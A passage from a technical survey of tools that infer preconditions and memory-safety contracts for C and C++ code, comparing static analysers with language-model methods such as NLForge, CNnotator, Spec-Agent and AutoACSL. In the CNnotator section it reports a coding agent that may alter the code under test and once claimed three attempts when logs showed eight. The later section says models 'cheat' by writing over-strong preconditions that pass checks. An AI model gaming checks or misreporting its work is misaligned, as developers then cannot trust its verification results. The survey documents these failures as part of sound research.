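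Lu and colleagues tested the tool on 281 programs and passed its contracts to Frama-C, a verifier for C. Frama-C fully proved the contracts for 68 programs, compared with 10 for AutoDeduct, an existing tool. Most of the successes were small programs with a single loop. The tool failed on 21 of the 31 functions from openHiTLS, and Frama-C could not fully prove the contracts for the other 10. The tool does not support nested loops, linked lists or operators such as `%` and `<<`.

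### Unknown functions, arithmetic and undecidability

An analyser can follow a call only if it has the callee's code or a handwritten summary. When it has neither, Pulse-X assumes that the call changes only its return value and whatever its pointer arguments refer to, which could now contain anything. If the unknown function requires a non-null argument, the analyser cannot discover that requirement, so the caller's precondition will omit it.

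Unknown calls produce false reports as well. On a newer version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X reported 30 issues. Le and colleagues judged 15 to be real, 5 doubtful and 10 probably false, and the maintainers accepted all 15 real ones. One false report was of a leak in a function that stores a new lock in a global structure. The structure's address came from library calls whose code was unavailable, so the analyser did not treat the structure as global and reported the lock as leaked. Suppressing every report that involved unknown code would have removed all the false ones, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs.

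Even a built-in summary can be wrong. Pulse-X, like SILC, treats freeing a null pointer as an error, which would add an unnecessary condition to `set_label`.

Pulse-X also calculates with ordinary fractions, which have no largest value, so it cannot discover that `len + 1` in `set_label` must not overflow.

Better engineering could remove some of these limits, but not all. No program can decide for every function and every input whether the function eventually stops. A function that runs an arbitrary computation and then dereferences null is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, so a tool that could always find the weakest precondition could also decide whether any computation stops. Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, start from the same limit and have a language model propose the contracts, which they then test.

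## Asking a language model what the code assumes

A simpler way to find out what a function needs is to show it to a language model and ask. The model doesn't prove its answer, and in the methods described here no formal tool checks it. (CNnotator, by contrast, has a model write contracts that another program can test.) But a model can answer where a logical analyser cannot continue, such as at a loop with no known invariant or a call to an unknown library.

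### GPT-4o and the lighttpd web server

Galois' *Function Argument Nullability Using an LLM* describes an early test. Galois develops c2rust, which translates C into Rust. The tool has to determine which function arguments may be null, because Rust gives those pointers a different type. c2rust already had a static analysis for this, so the researchers built a second analysis around GPT-4o and ran both on lighttpd, an open-source web server.

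For each function, a script sent GPT-4o a request containing the whole source file. For each pointer argument, GPT-4o had to determine whether the function ever dereferences it without first checking it for null, list the places where this happens, and explain its reasoning. The prompt ended with "Go slow and try hard to analyze the program correctly." An argument with no unchecked dereference counted as nullable, and any other as non-null.

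The two analyses agreed on 535 of 849 arguments (63%). The researchers then read the code for 14 of the 314 disagreements:

| Static analysis | GPT-4o | Arguments | Inspected | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-null | Non-null | 462 | 0 | – |
| Non-null | Nullable | 129 | 8 | 2 |
| Nullable | Non-null | 185 | 6 | 6 |
| Nullable | Nullable | 73 | 0 | – |

GPT-4o was right in all six inspected cases where it disagreed with the static analysis by answering "non-null", but in only two of the eight where it disagreed by answering "nullable". These samples are very small. A model that is right 70% of the time would get all six right about 12% of the time. The eight "nullable" cases are also weak evidence of how accurate GPT-4o's "nullable" answers are in general, since nobody inspected the 73 that matched the static analysis.

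Many of the mistakes were simple. For one function, GPT-4o reported no dereference of the argument `con`, although the code contains `con->write_queue` with no check. For another, it did not recognise that `memcpy` reads from the buffer it copies. In a third case, it found the dereference but described the pointer as "implicitly checked", although the code did not check it.

The imbalance may arise because "non-null" is easier to establish. One unchecked dereference is enough, and a reader can confirm it at that line. To establish "nullable", the model has to rule out unchecked dereferences everywhere, including through copies of the pointer. GPT-4o missed that `gw_handle_trigger` copies its argument `p_d` into a local variable `p` and dereferences `p`.

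A yes-or-no answer also loses detail. `deflate_compress_cleanup` dereferences its argument `r` only if another call returns an error. GPT-4o wrongly reported that the function never dereferences `r`, but "non-null" would have been incomplete too, because it omits that condition.

The run cost over $100, probably in part because the script sent the whole file again for every function. Galois expected to cut this to $10 or less. Galois's static analysis costs almost nothing to run, but it took expertise to build and works only on well-behaved programs. GPT-4o can use variable names and common coding patterns, which the static analysis ignores, but a badly named argument or a wrong comment can cause wrong answers. Galois concluded that the model's answers are usable only where errors do no harm or something else checks them.

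### Whether a caller passes null, and whether the function fails

Some of the disagreements are not errors at all, because the two analyses answer different questions. The static analysis works forwards from the callers to find out whether any of them passes null. GPT-4o worked backwards from the dereferences to find out whether the function fails if it receives null. Both can be right about the same argument, which gives four combinations:

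| | Function fails on null | Function handles null |
|---|---|---|
| **No caller passes null** | The function has an assumption, and the program meets it (462) | The function is safe, and its null check is currently unnecessary (129) |
| **Some caller may pass null** | The program may dereference null (185) | The function is safe, and its null check is needed (73) |

Each number is a count of the arguments that the two analyses put in that cell, including any they put there by mistake. Judging by the inspected cases, many of the 129 probably belong in the cell to their left.

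Only the backward question reveals an assumption, because `reset_score` needs a valid record whoever calls it. The forward analysis describes the current callers. If they all pass valid records, it classes `u` as non-null, but that result could change as soon as someone adds `reset_score(find_user(7))`.

The 185 arguments in the lower left have the same form as that call, but they are unlikely to all be bugs. Galois describes its static analysis as overly conservative in many cases, partly because it ignores null checks, so many of those callers probably never pass null.

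Which kind of error matters more depends on the purpose. For c2rust, a wrong "non-null" can crash the translated code, while a wrong "nullable" only makes it wordier. For someone writing a new caller, a wrong "nullable" is worse because it hides a real assumption, whereas a wrong "non-null" leads at worst to an unnecessary check. All the errors that the researchers found in GPT-4o's output were wrong "nullable" answers.

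Newer models should make fewer simple mistakes. But each request in this setup contained a single file, and a better model would not fix that limit. If a function passes its argument to a function in another file, the request does not show what happens to it there.

### Passing conditions from callee to caller

NLForge, which Li and Song introduced in May 2026, avoids this problem by summarising each function before the functions that call it, as Pulse does. Unlike Pulse, it has a language model write the summaries, largely in ordinary English. Li and Song chose English because models have learned from so much of it and it can express things that a formal notation cannot.

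The system works in these steps:

1. A conventional program extracts every function, with the types and macros it uses, and records which functions call which.
2. It sorts the functions so that each one comes after those it calls. If functions call each other in a circle, NLForge summarises the whole group, and repeats this up to a limit if the summaries change.
3. For each function, the model summarises what the function allocates, frees and initialises. The prompt contains the function's code and the summaries of its callees.
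4. The model writes the function's preconditions.
5. The model checks the function's body on the assumption that those preconditions hold. It reports any remaining error as a bug and drops any precondition that callers don't need to meet.

Each precondition is a record with a few fixed fields. For `set_label`, one record might be:

```text
{ target: "text", contract_kind: "buffer_size", size_expr: "len",
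  description: "text needs at least len readable bytes" }
```

The field `contract_kind` has five possible values: `disallow_null`, `allow_null`, `not_freed`, `initialized` and `buffer_size`. The description can be any text.

When a function calls another, the model has to decide which of the callee's conditions the caller already ensures. Take a function that calls the rewritten `set_label`, the version that copies the text before freeing the old label:

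```c
int rename_item(struct item *it, const char *text) {
    if (it == NULL || text == NULL)
        return -1;
    set_label(it, text, strlen(text));
    return 0;
}
```

Applied correctly, NLForge's method would sort the conditions like this:

| What `set_label` needs | Kind | Who ensures it |
|---|---|---|
| `it` is not null | `disallow_null` | `rename_item`, with its null check |
| `text` has `len` readable bytes | `buffer_size` | `rename_item`, by measuring the text with `strlen` |
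| Nobody has freed `it`, `text` or the old label | `not_freed` | The callers of `rename_item` |
| The program has set the label field | `initialized` | The callers of `rename_item` |

`rename_item` cannot test whether memory is live or initialised, so its callers must ensure both. They must also ensure that `text` ends in a zero byte, because `rename_item` calls `strlen` on it. `rename_item` does check for null, so its summary can record that both arguments may be null.

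For the check in step 5, NLForge inserts the callee's conditions as a comment before the call and its effects as a comment after it. The model goes through the caller's body statement by statement, checking whether each condition holds and updating its description of the state of memory.

A separate pass checks ownership by comparing the memory a function allocates with the memory it frees. If the function doesn't free a block, return it, or store it where the caller can reach it, the pass reports a leak. If the function returns the block or stores it there without freeing it, the caller becomes responsible for freeing it.

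The five kinds leave out some of what `set_label` needs. No kind requires the old label to be null or the start of a heap block, so a label that points to a string literal would satisfy `not_freed`. The original `set_label` also needed `text` not to point into the old label, and no kind covers such a relation between two pointers. A model could put either condition in a description, but the form has no matching category to prompt it.

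NLForge also relies on the model's memory when it has no source code for a library function such as `free`. It prompts the model for the documented behaviour and supplies only the function's name. A good model should report that `free` accepts a null pointer, which SILC and Pulse-X get wrong. But whether `memcpy` accepts a null pointer when the length is zero depends on which version of C the program uses, and the function's name does not show that.

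NLForge can also miss conditions when code calls a function through a pointer. If nothing else has already worked out which function the call reaches, NLForge skips the call, and none of that function's conditions reach the caller.

### NLForge against conventional verifiers

Li and Song tested the system on 2,786 tasks from the 2026 International Competition on Software Verification. Each task consists of a program, a property to verify and the expected result (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). The properties were memory safety, the release of all memory before the program ends, and the absence of integer overflow.

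Li and Song's counts of "true positives" are ambiguous because they define a positive as a program that satisfies the property, but then discuss true positives as bugs found. Their scoring formula implies that a true positive must be a violation that the tool correctly reported. It gives one point for a true positive and two for a true negative, while SV-COMP gives one point for an unsafe program and two for a safe one. For instance, SV-COMP (2026) lists 185 safe and 36 unsafe tasks in its array category for memory safety, with a maximum score of 406, which is 2 × 185 + 36.

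On that reading, adding up the paper's three categories gives these results:

| Tool | Violations found (of 1,266) | Violations missed | Safe tasks recognised (of 1,520) | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 1,166 | 354 | 0 |
| NLForge, GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 1,290 | 230 | 0 |
| NLForge, Qwen3.5-27B | 1,181 | 85 | 1,190 | 330 | 0 |
| NLForge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,160 | 106 | 1,096 | 424 | 0 |
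| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 1,365 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 1,263 | 0 | 301 |
| UAutomizer | 620 | 0 | 1,271 | 0 | 895 |

CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes but left 247 tasks undecided, 92 of them unsafe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, NLForge found at least 88 violations that CPAchecker had not, and missed four. But it raised false alarms on 23% of the safe tasks, and on 44% of those in the data-structure category, which includes linked lists and arrays.

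Sonnet's "safe" answers were right in 1,166 of 1,170 cases, so on these tasks they were much more reliable than its warnings. Not every model's "safe" answers are this reliable. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than Sonnet, but 165 of its 1,455 "safe" answers were wrong.

The competition subtracts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a missed violation. Under this scoring, CPAchecker gets 3,904 points on these tasks and NLForge with Sonnet gets −2,198, while a tool that never gave an answer would get zero. The penalties suit a contest between tools meant to prove their answers. Li and Song recommend NLForge for finding bugs and deciding which to look at first, but not as a replacement for a verifier. The competition's tasks and expected results are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

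To measure the effect of the summaries, Li and Song also gave three of the models each program whole, in a single prompt. Here are the errors of the three models combined:

| Category | Missed, whole program | Missed, with summaries | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet (small synthetic tests) | 48 | 56 | 523 | 416 |
| Data structures | 169 | 128 | 328 | 522 |
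| Control flow | 84 | 32 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 301 | 216 | 863 | 948 |

With summaries, the models missed 85 fewer violations, which is the result emphasised in the paper. But they also raised 85 more false alarms, so the total number of wrong answers was 1,164 with or without summaries.

The total combines very different results across categories. In the control-flow category, where many tasks come from real device drivers and OpenSSL, wrong answers fell from 96 to 42. Qwen, the model that ran on a desktop graphics card, improved most there, missing 9 violations instead of 44. In the data-structure category, wrong answers rose from 497 to 650. A summary that overstates a condition can make a correct caller look wrong, and the mistake then spreads to every function further up the call chain. Li and Song acknowledge that composition can amplify errors this way.

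None of this tests the preconditions directly. Li and Song did not compare individual records with a correct list, and a verdict on a whole program can be right even if some of its summaries are wrong. Step 5 provides some protection against omissions. If the model does not record that `it` must not be null, the later check should report a dereference that no precondition covers. But the same model performs both steps and may miss the same thing twice.

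### Listing the choices in generated code

AssumptionMiner (July 2026) is aimed specifically at generated code. It gives a model both the prompt and the finished code, so the model can compare what the programmer asked for with what the code does.

Under Wu's definition, a proposition is an implicit assumption if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative to it also satisfies the prompt but would make the code behave differently on some input.

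The third condition limits the definition to assumptions that reflect a choice between possible versions of the code. "`u` is not null" qualifies for `reset_score`, since a version with a null check would behave differently when `u` is null. But `reset_score` also needs `u` to point to memory that has not been freed. C has no test for that, so any version that takes a pointer and sets the score has the same requirement. Because there is no alternative to name, this requirement arguably falls outside Wu's definition, although a caller needs to know about it at least as much as the null assumption.

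The two-part extraction prompt first tells the model to list every design decision that the original prompt did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. It then tells the model to put each decision into a record with a category, a description, the alternatives and a confidence score. On 30 tasks, this prompt had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for simply asking for a list of assumptions. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct assumptions that the model listed).

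Wu sorted the assumptions in 180 Python tasks, 676 in all, into six categories:

| Category | Examples | Share of assumptions | Share of tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Input format, boundary checks | 30% | 86% |
| Error policy | Exceptions, special return values | 25% | 81% |
| Performance | Choice of algorithm, caching | 22% | 76% |
| Data format | Return type, nullability | 21% | 75% |
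| Persistence | Where data is stored | 1% | 4% |
| Security | Passwords, access control | 1% | 3% |

The main result is an F1 of 0.816 from a combination of two open models. The scoring counts an assumption as correct if its category matches one in the reference list for that task, whatever the description. This standard is very easy to meet, since four of the categories each appear in at least three quarters of the tasks. A program that ignored the code and guessed those four categories every time would make 720 guesses, of which about 572 would be right. Its F1 would be 2 × 572 / (720 + 676), or about 0.82. The 0.816 is therefore no evidence that the models found the actual assumptions.

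The score falls to 0.66 under a stricter measure, which also requires the description to refer to the same decision as the reference. This figure is approximate because a program judges whether the two descriptions have similar meanings, and it agreed with a person on 24 of 30 test pairs. Wu considers extracting individual decisions far from solved.

Another problem is that GPT-4o wrote the reference list, using the same prompt. Wu therefore sets aside GPT-4o's own scores (0.884 by category and 0.806 by decision) and relies on the other models. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the entries for 30 of the tasks. They removed 2 of 111 assumptions and changed the category of 8, so most of what GPT-4o listed was reasonable. But they checked only the listed entries, so any assumption GPT-4o overlooked is still missing from the reference, and a model that finds it loses points for precision.

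Very little of this concerns memory. The tasks are all in Python, which frees memory automatically and checks every list index, so lifetime, ownership and buffer length hardly arise. Wu counts nullability under data format, and boundary checks under input validation, without scoring either separately. Input validation is the category closest to preconditions, since it covers what the code expects of its callers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the better of the two open models on the stricter measure, found only 60% of the assumptions in that category, compared with 89% for error policy. Wu suggests that input validation assumptions are easy to miss because they are often just a one-line check with no distinctive words. The usual problem in C is a missing check, which leaves no such line for a model to find.

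AssumptionMiner also links each assumption to lines of code, so that a programmer can change one assumption and have only the linked lines rewritten. This method changed less code than the others Wu tried, but 17% of the revised programs no longer compiled, mostly because a change in one place left another part of the code out of date.

### Reading nullability from a model's activations

A model may contain information about a program that does not appear in its output. As the model processes code, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the code from those numbers alone.

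The common linear kind computes a probability as follows:

p = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, c is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for nullability, a researcher runs a language model on programs for which they already know which variables may be null, and records the activations where the program reads each variable. The researcher then fits w and c to the known answers, without changing the language model, and tests the probe on programs it has not seen.

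In 2025, dmodel published a study of how language models handle values that may be null. The researchers wrote 15 small programs that use such values and had models of various sizes, at various stages of training, complete them. The models learned to handle null within a local piece of code, well enough to satisfy many of the Python type checker's requirements, before they learned how it flows through a whole program. The researchers then trained a probe to determine, each time a program reads a variable, whether the model represents that variable as nullable. This representation develops as models get larger and train for longer.

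In `reset_score(find_user(7))`, the null value comes from another function, so it is the kind of case that the models learned later.

Activations can also contain information that a model's output does not reflect. In *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of code correctness in the activations of four models. They gave the models pairs of solutions to the same task, one right and one wrong, and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. From these differences they extracted the main direction in which the activations for right and wrong solutions differ. They could then score new code by how far its activations lie in that direction.

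This score identified correct solutions better than either the probability the model assigned to the code or the confidence it stated when asked. In one example, CodeLlama 7B gave a higher probability to a wrong solution than to a right one. On one benchmark, choosing among several generated solutions by the internal score raised the success rate by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for the best existing method. So a model can produce wrong code even when its activations contain evidence that the code is wrong.

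### Whether the signal shows what the code relies on

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about null, but not that the model used that information when it generated the code. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of similar work on grammar, raises this objection to probes and cites evidence that it is sometimes justified. It also raises a second objection, that a probe may learn the answer itself from irrelevant patterns in its labelled examples.

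The second objection is easier to answer. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that look for hazards in pictures of building sites, uses pairs of matching images and never splits a pair between training and testing, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a scene from training. The equivalent for nullability would be to keep all variants of a program on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe might just learn that a variable called `result` is often null.

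Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to find out whether it uses the information. They could alter them while the model writes `reset_score`, so that the probe's reading for `u` moves from "nullable" to "non-null", and see whether a null check disappears from the output. If the code stays the same, the null check probably did not depend on that signal.

Even a positive result would describe how the model came to write the code, whereas an assumption depends only on how the code behaves. The signal can therefore miss an assumption or indicate one that the code doesn't make. For example, a model may represent `u` as nullable but write `u->score = 0` with no check, so the function still needs `u` to be non-null. It may also represent `u` as non-null and add a check anyway, in which case the function doesn't depend on `u` being non-null.

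dmodel's probe also doesn't match the question that reveals assumptions, because it addresses the forward question of whether a variable may be null at a certain point. The backward question reveals assumptions and requires only the finished code. Galois's two analyses differed in the same way.

A probe could still be useful if its reading were compared with the code. If the probe indicates that `u` may be null and the next line dereferences it unchecked, either the model had information it did not use or the probe is wrong. A programmer would have reason to check that line in both cases. Engler and colleagues used the same idea when they searched for contradictory beliefs in human-written code, but they had to infer both beliefs from the source. The comparison would require access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service do not normally provide.

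## Generating contracts with a model and checking them by machine

A tool can have a model propose a contract and a second program test or prove it. Byrnes and Dodds call this guess-and-check, and argue that nobody has to trust the model as long as the checker is trustworthy. The model can also use the result of a failed check in its next attempt. But each checker catches only certain mistakes, and most miss preconditions that are stricter than necessary.

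### What a passed check establishes

Current tools use several kinds of check. In this table, an allowed input is one that satisfies the contract's precondition:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One test | No detected error on one input | Any other input |
| Many generated tests, or fuzzing | No detected error on the inputs tried | Inputs that the generator rarely or never produces |
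| Bounded model checking | No error on any allowed input, in runs up to a fixed length | Longer runs |
| Proof | No error on any allowed input, in runs of any length | Kinds of error that the verifier does not cover |

Bounded model checking translates a function into a logical formula, with each loop repeated up to a fixed number of times. A solver then searches for an input that causes an error.

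Random tests are more likely to catch a common error in a contract than a rare one. If a contract is wrong for 1% of the states that a generator produces, 100 independent tests will all pass about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 3%, the chance falls to about 5%. So 100 tests will probably expose a common mistake, but they could easily miss an overflow that only the largest possible length triggers.

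A failed test provides an input for which the function's behavior doesn't match the contract, but a failed proof attempt may only mean that the verifier needed more guidance.

### Ownership annotations for small C functions

CNnotator, Byrnes and Dodds's tool, writes contracts in CN. For `array_3`, which sets `n` elements of an array to 7, a suitable annotation is:

```c
void array_3(int *arr, int n)
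/*@ requires take A = each (i32 i; 0i32 <= i && i < n)
                      { RW<int>(array_shift<int>(arr, i)) };
    ensures  take B = each (i32 i; 0i32 <= i && i < n)
                      { RW<int>(array_shift<int>(arr, i)) }; @*/
```

`array_shift<int>(arr, i)` is the address of element `i`, and `RW<int>` is permission to read and write the integer there. The `requires` part takes this permission from the caller for elements 0 to n − 1, and the `ensures` part gives it back.

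To produce such an annotation, CNnotator merges the project's C files into one and handles one function at a time:

1. It asks the model whether the function is inherently unsafe, for example because it always frees a block twice. If so, the tool records the model's reasons and moves on.
2. Otherwise it asks for an annotation. The prompt contains the whole project and a guide to CN of about 400 lines, because models have seen little CN in training.
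3. CN generates 100 heap states that satisfy the precondition and runs the function on each, comparing its memory accesses with the permissions in the contract.
4. If a test fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to six times.

If the model had written `i < n - 1`, the function's last write would have been outside the memory it had permission to use, and a test would have failed.

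OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 30 of 31 functions, 28 of them at the first attempt. GPT-4o succeeded on 22 and o3-mini on 20. A first attempt could include up to three tries if the syntax was wrong, because CN's syntax messages did little to help the models.

The researchers then read all of o3's accepted annotations, and the other models' annotations for the harder functions. They found none that failed on untested inputs, so 100 tests seem to have been enough for code this simple. The test programs were mostly short, so the results don't show how well the method works on large ones. None involved casts between types or complex pointer arithmetic. o3 and Claude Sonnet had written the 17 harder functions, so o3 was partly working on its own code. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on the same functions.

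Byrnes and Dodds also built a version on Claude Code, an agent that edits files directly. It took less than a day to build and worked about as well in limited trials. They warn that such an agent may change the function under test when it cannot find an annotation. In one run, the agent reported three attempts when the logs showed eight. Guess-and-check is reliable only if the model cannot alter the code under test or the record of the results.

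### Contracts for large C++ libraries

Suresh and colleagues applied the approach to much larger programs in May 2026. Their tool, Spec-Agent, wrote contracts for 651 functions in BDE, a collection of C++ libraries, and 508 in BlazingMQ, a message-queue system. The two projects total over four million lines.

Spec-Agent first decides what kind of logic each contract needs. A function with a loop needs statements about every element of a collection, so its contract must use quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). If the existing tests show that a function uses the heap, its contract must use separation logic. A function with both features needs both, and simpler functions need only "and", "or" and "not". The tool rejects any contract that lacks the required kind of operator.

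A coding agent then turns each function's unit tests into a fuzz harness, a program that makes the same kind of call with many different inputs. A language model proposes a contract, and Spec-Agent compiles it into assertions and runs the harness. If an input violates the contract, the model receives that input and tries again.

One of the resulting contracts is for `Log::format`, which writes text to a buffer. It requires `format` and `buffer` to be non-null and `buffer` to have `numBytes` live bytes. The function's types do not record these nullability and bounds conditions.

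The following table compares Spec-Agent with Claude Code running Opus 4.6, which had the same tests and harnesses. A valid contract is one that passed every test run, and a trivial one reduces to "true". The last column combines the other two:

| Library | Method | Valid | Trivial, as share of valid | Valid and not trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDE | Spec-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 85.87% | 5.84% | 80.9% |
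| BDE | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 81.48% | 17.34% | 67.4% |
| BlazingMQ | Spec-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 77.73% | 16.94% | 64.6% |
| BlazingMQ | Spec-Agent, Qwen2.5-32B | 72.41% | 6.13% | 68.0% |
| BlazingMQ | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 66.69% | 11.92% | 58.7% |

Leaving out the trivial contracts widens Spec-Agent's lead on BDE. On BlazingMQ, it roughly halves Qwen3-Coder-Next's lead and puts an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, in first place. Most failures were contracts that did not compile. Spec-Agent was also much cheaper than Claude Code, at about $4 for BDE compared with $41.

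Fuzzing caught mistakes in 0.4% of the BDE contracts and 8.0% of the BlazingMQ contracts that had passed the unit tests. Two experts also read a random sample of 100 contracts per library and found none that were wrong.

However, one of the paper's example contracts looks wrong. It is for a function that copies a linked list, and its precondition refers to the i-th node as `rhs.d_head_p + i`. That expression means the i-th node in an array, but the function allocates each node separately and links it to the next. As printed, the contract requires live memory at addresses where the list may have no nodes. The paper's appendix gives a different contract for the same function, and that one steps through the list correctly.

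CNnotator and Spec-Agent miss opposite kinds of errors. CN generates its test inputs from the precondition, so a missing condition will probably make a test fail. Spec-Agent's inputs come from harnesses built on unit tests, which mostly make valid calls. If no harness passes null, a contract that doesn't exclude null will still pass. A trivial contract may therefore mean either that the function is safe for every caller or that no harness made an unsafe call.

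Few of the valid contracts used separation logic. With Qwen3.5-35B, the only Spec-Agent model with a published breakdown, it appeared in 65 of 554 valid contracts for BDE and 30 of 389 for BlazingMQ. The success rates in the table therefore mostly reflect contracts about values and simple pointer checks, and are weaker evidence about lifetime and ownership.

### What static analysis adds

AutoACSL and AutoFraming, both by Zhou and colleagues, are designed to produce a proof instead of passed tests. Both tools first run a static analysis. A language model then writes contracts in ACSL, the contract language of the verifier Frama-C, and revises them when a proof fails.

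AutoACSL's prompt lists the function's arithmetic operations, loop limits and possible return values, taken from the analysis. When a model was asked for a complete contract for `array_average` without this list, it required `size` to be positive but included no bound to prevent the running total from overflowing. Frama-C then reported a possible overflow. With the list, the model included the bound.

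Zhou and colleagues tested the tool on 604 programs. With Gemini 3, 98% of the contracts had no syntax errors, and Frama-C fully proved 96% of those, or about 94% of all the contracts. Grok 4.1 produced more syntax errors, and Frama-C fully proved about 67% of all its contracts. For programs that combine pointers and loops, Frama-C fully proved 77% of Gemini 3's contracts, compared with 44% when the prompt contained only the code.

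AutoFraming leaves less of the contract to the model. Its analysis generates the clauses about which memory regions must not overlap and which ones the function may change. The model writes the rest and may not delete or weaken those clauses. Zhou and colleagues count a success when Frama-C accepts everything in the contract about which memory changes and what the new values depend on. AutoFraming with Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 78 of 84 functions from real C programs, compared with 28 for the earlier tool, Preguss.

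The researchers also tested weaker versions of AutoFraming. When the model received the results of the analysis but had to write the clauses itself, it succeeded on 54 functions. With only feedback from the verifier, it succeeded on 53. So in this experiment, giving the model the analysis made almost no difference, and the gain came from having a program write the clauses.

The 84 functions exclude any whose contract would need a specially defined predicate, as contracts for linked lists often do. On the excluded functions, Preguss succeeded only 3.3% of the time, and the paper gives no result for AutoFraming.

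### When a proof fails

For one function, `set_iv`, AutoFraming's analysis found that the code changes a single 16-byte region. Gemini kept the clause naming that region, and the proof succeeded. GPT-5.2 split the region into four pieces, and the verifier ran out of time. Both versions cover the same 16 bytes, so the timeout did not mean that GPT-5.2's contract was wrong.

This problem is worse in VeriFast, a C verifier based on separation logic. It usually needs detailed instructions as well as a contract. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `append_tail`, which adds a node to the end of a linked list. The function has 16 lines of code, but proving it takes another 34 lines of supporting statements. Its precondition, `llist(head)`, means that `head` is the start of a list with no cycles. Before the proof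 can use the first node, an `open` statement has to replace `llist(head)` with its definition. Later, a `close` statement has to turn the definition back into `llist(head)`.

Fan and colleagues tested three models on 303 functions. Each function came in three versions, one with a description in English and two with formal contracts already supplied. Each model had one attempt at each version, with no feedback from the verifier. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 results (31.4%). For the English version, the only one in which the models had to write the contract from scratch, it accepted 24.6%. The rate also varied a lot with the type of function:

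| Type of function | Accepted by VeriFast |
|---|---|
| Simple use of the heap | 51.2% |
| Recursive structures, such as lists | 30.9% |
| Concurrency | 12.3% |
| Loops | 11.4% |

The researchers then repaired 354 of the failures by hand, fixing 1,652 errors. Only 6% of these were logical mistakes, such as a loop invariant that was too weak. Another 23% were syntax or type errors. The remaining 71% were statements that were logically acceptable but did not give VeriFast enough help, often because an `open` or `close` was missing. A VeriFast feature that inserts some of these statements automatically could have fixed 39.4% of the `open` and `close` errors.

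VeriFast's 31.4% and o3's 30 out of 31 in CNnotator measure different skills. CNnotator's tests need no loop invariants or `open` statements, and its models could try again after an error.

A contract can also differ from what the programmer asked for. When the models worked from English descriptions, they wrote contracts weaker than the description in 114 of 909 cases and stronger in 103. They also changed what the source code does in 9% of all results. VeriFast does not check for these differences because it compares the code only with the contract in the same file.

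### Preconditions that demand too much

Some contracts pass because they are too strong. In Hoare's logic, if {P} C {Q} is valid and P′ implies P, then {P′} C {Q} is valid too. Adding conditions to the precondition can never make a valid contract invalid. Here are four possible preconditions for `array_3`, assuming that `n` is positive:

| Required length of `arr` | Check of `array_3` alone | Effect on callers |
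|---|---|---|
| n − 1 elements | Fails, because the last write is out of bounds | Would allow unsafe calls |
| n elements | Passes | Allows every safe call |
| 2n elements | Passes | Forbids safe calls with n to 2n − 1 elements |
| A length both above and below n | Passes, or runs no tests | Forbids every call |

Byrnes and Dodds describe the third case as a way for the model to "cheat". CN follows the contract and generates arrays of 2n elements, then runs the function, which fills the first half. Every test passes, and further tests would pass too. A proof would also succeed, because the function is safe for such arrays.

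The contract causes problems only when someone uses it. A caller that safely calls `array_3(arr, 10)` with a ten-element array will get a warning that the array needs 20 elements. A programmer might then needlessly double the array's size. If the caller received the array from its own caller, a tool may apply the same requirement to that caller too.

The last row shows the extreme case, a precondition that no caller can meet. A verifier will prove such a contract at once, even for a function that always dereferences null. A test generator will find no state that meets the precondition, so the result depends on whether the tool counts zero tests as a pass.

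A precondition can also contradict itself for only some inputs. Suppose a model writes the correct annotation for `array_3` and then adds a separate permission for the first element. In separation logic, two separate permissions cannot cover the same cell, so no state with a positive `n` satisfies the precondition. When `n` is zero, the array part covers no elements and the contradiction disappears. All 100 tests would then use an `n` of zero or less, so the loop would never run and the tests would pass without checking any writes.

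Repair loops make over-strong preconditions more likely, because the easiest way to get rid of a failing input is to forbid it. An over-strong precondition can also be too weak in other respects. For `parse_value`, a function that adds two numbers from a buffer, a model wrote a contract that required `len` to be positive and `buf` to be non-null. Neither condition is needed, because the function returns −1 when either fails. The contract did not require `buf` to point to readable memory, or forbid `eaten` from pointing into that memory. Frama-C still reported a full proof, so the proof cannot have covered memory safety.

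*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such contracts occur in Rust. It compared 7,081 generated contracts, which the verifier Verus had accepted along with their code, with reference contracts. Only 42.3% passed all the additional checks. About 0.1% had impossible preconditions. For about 9%, Verus could not prove that the precondition allowed every input that the reference allowed, so up to that share may demand too much, though some of those proofs may have failed for other reasons.

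The researchers also reviewed 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. Safe Rust prevents most lifetime and ownership errors, so these preconditions mostly concern values and indexes. There is no comparable count for memory contracts in C.

### Testing whether a precondition is too strong

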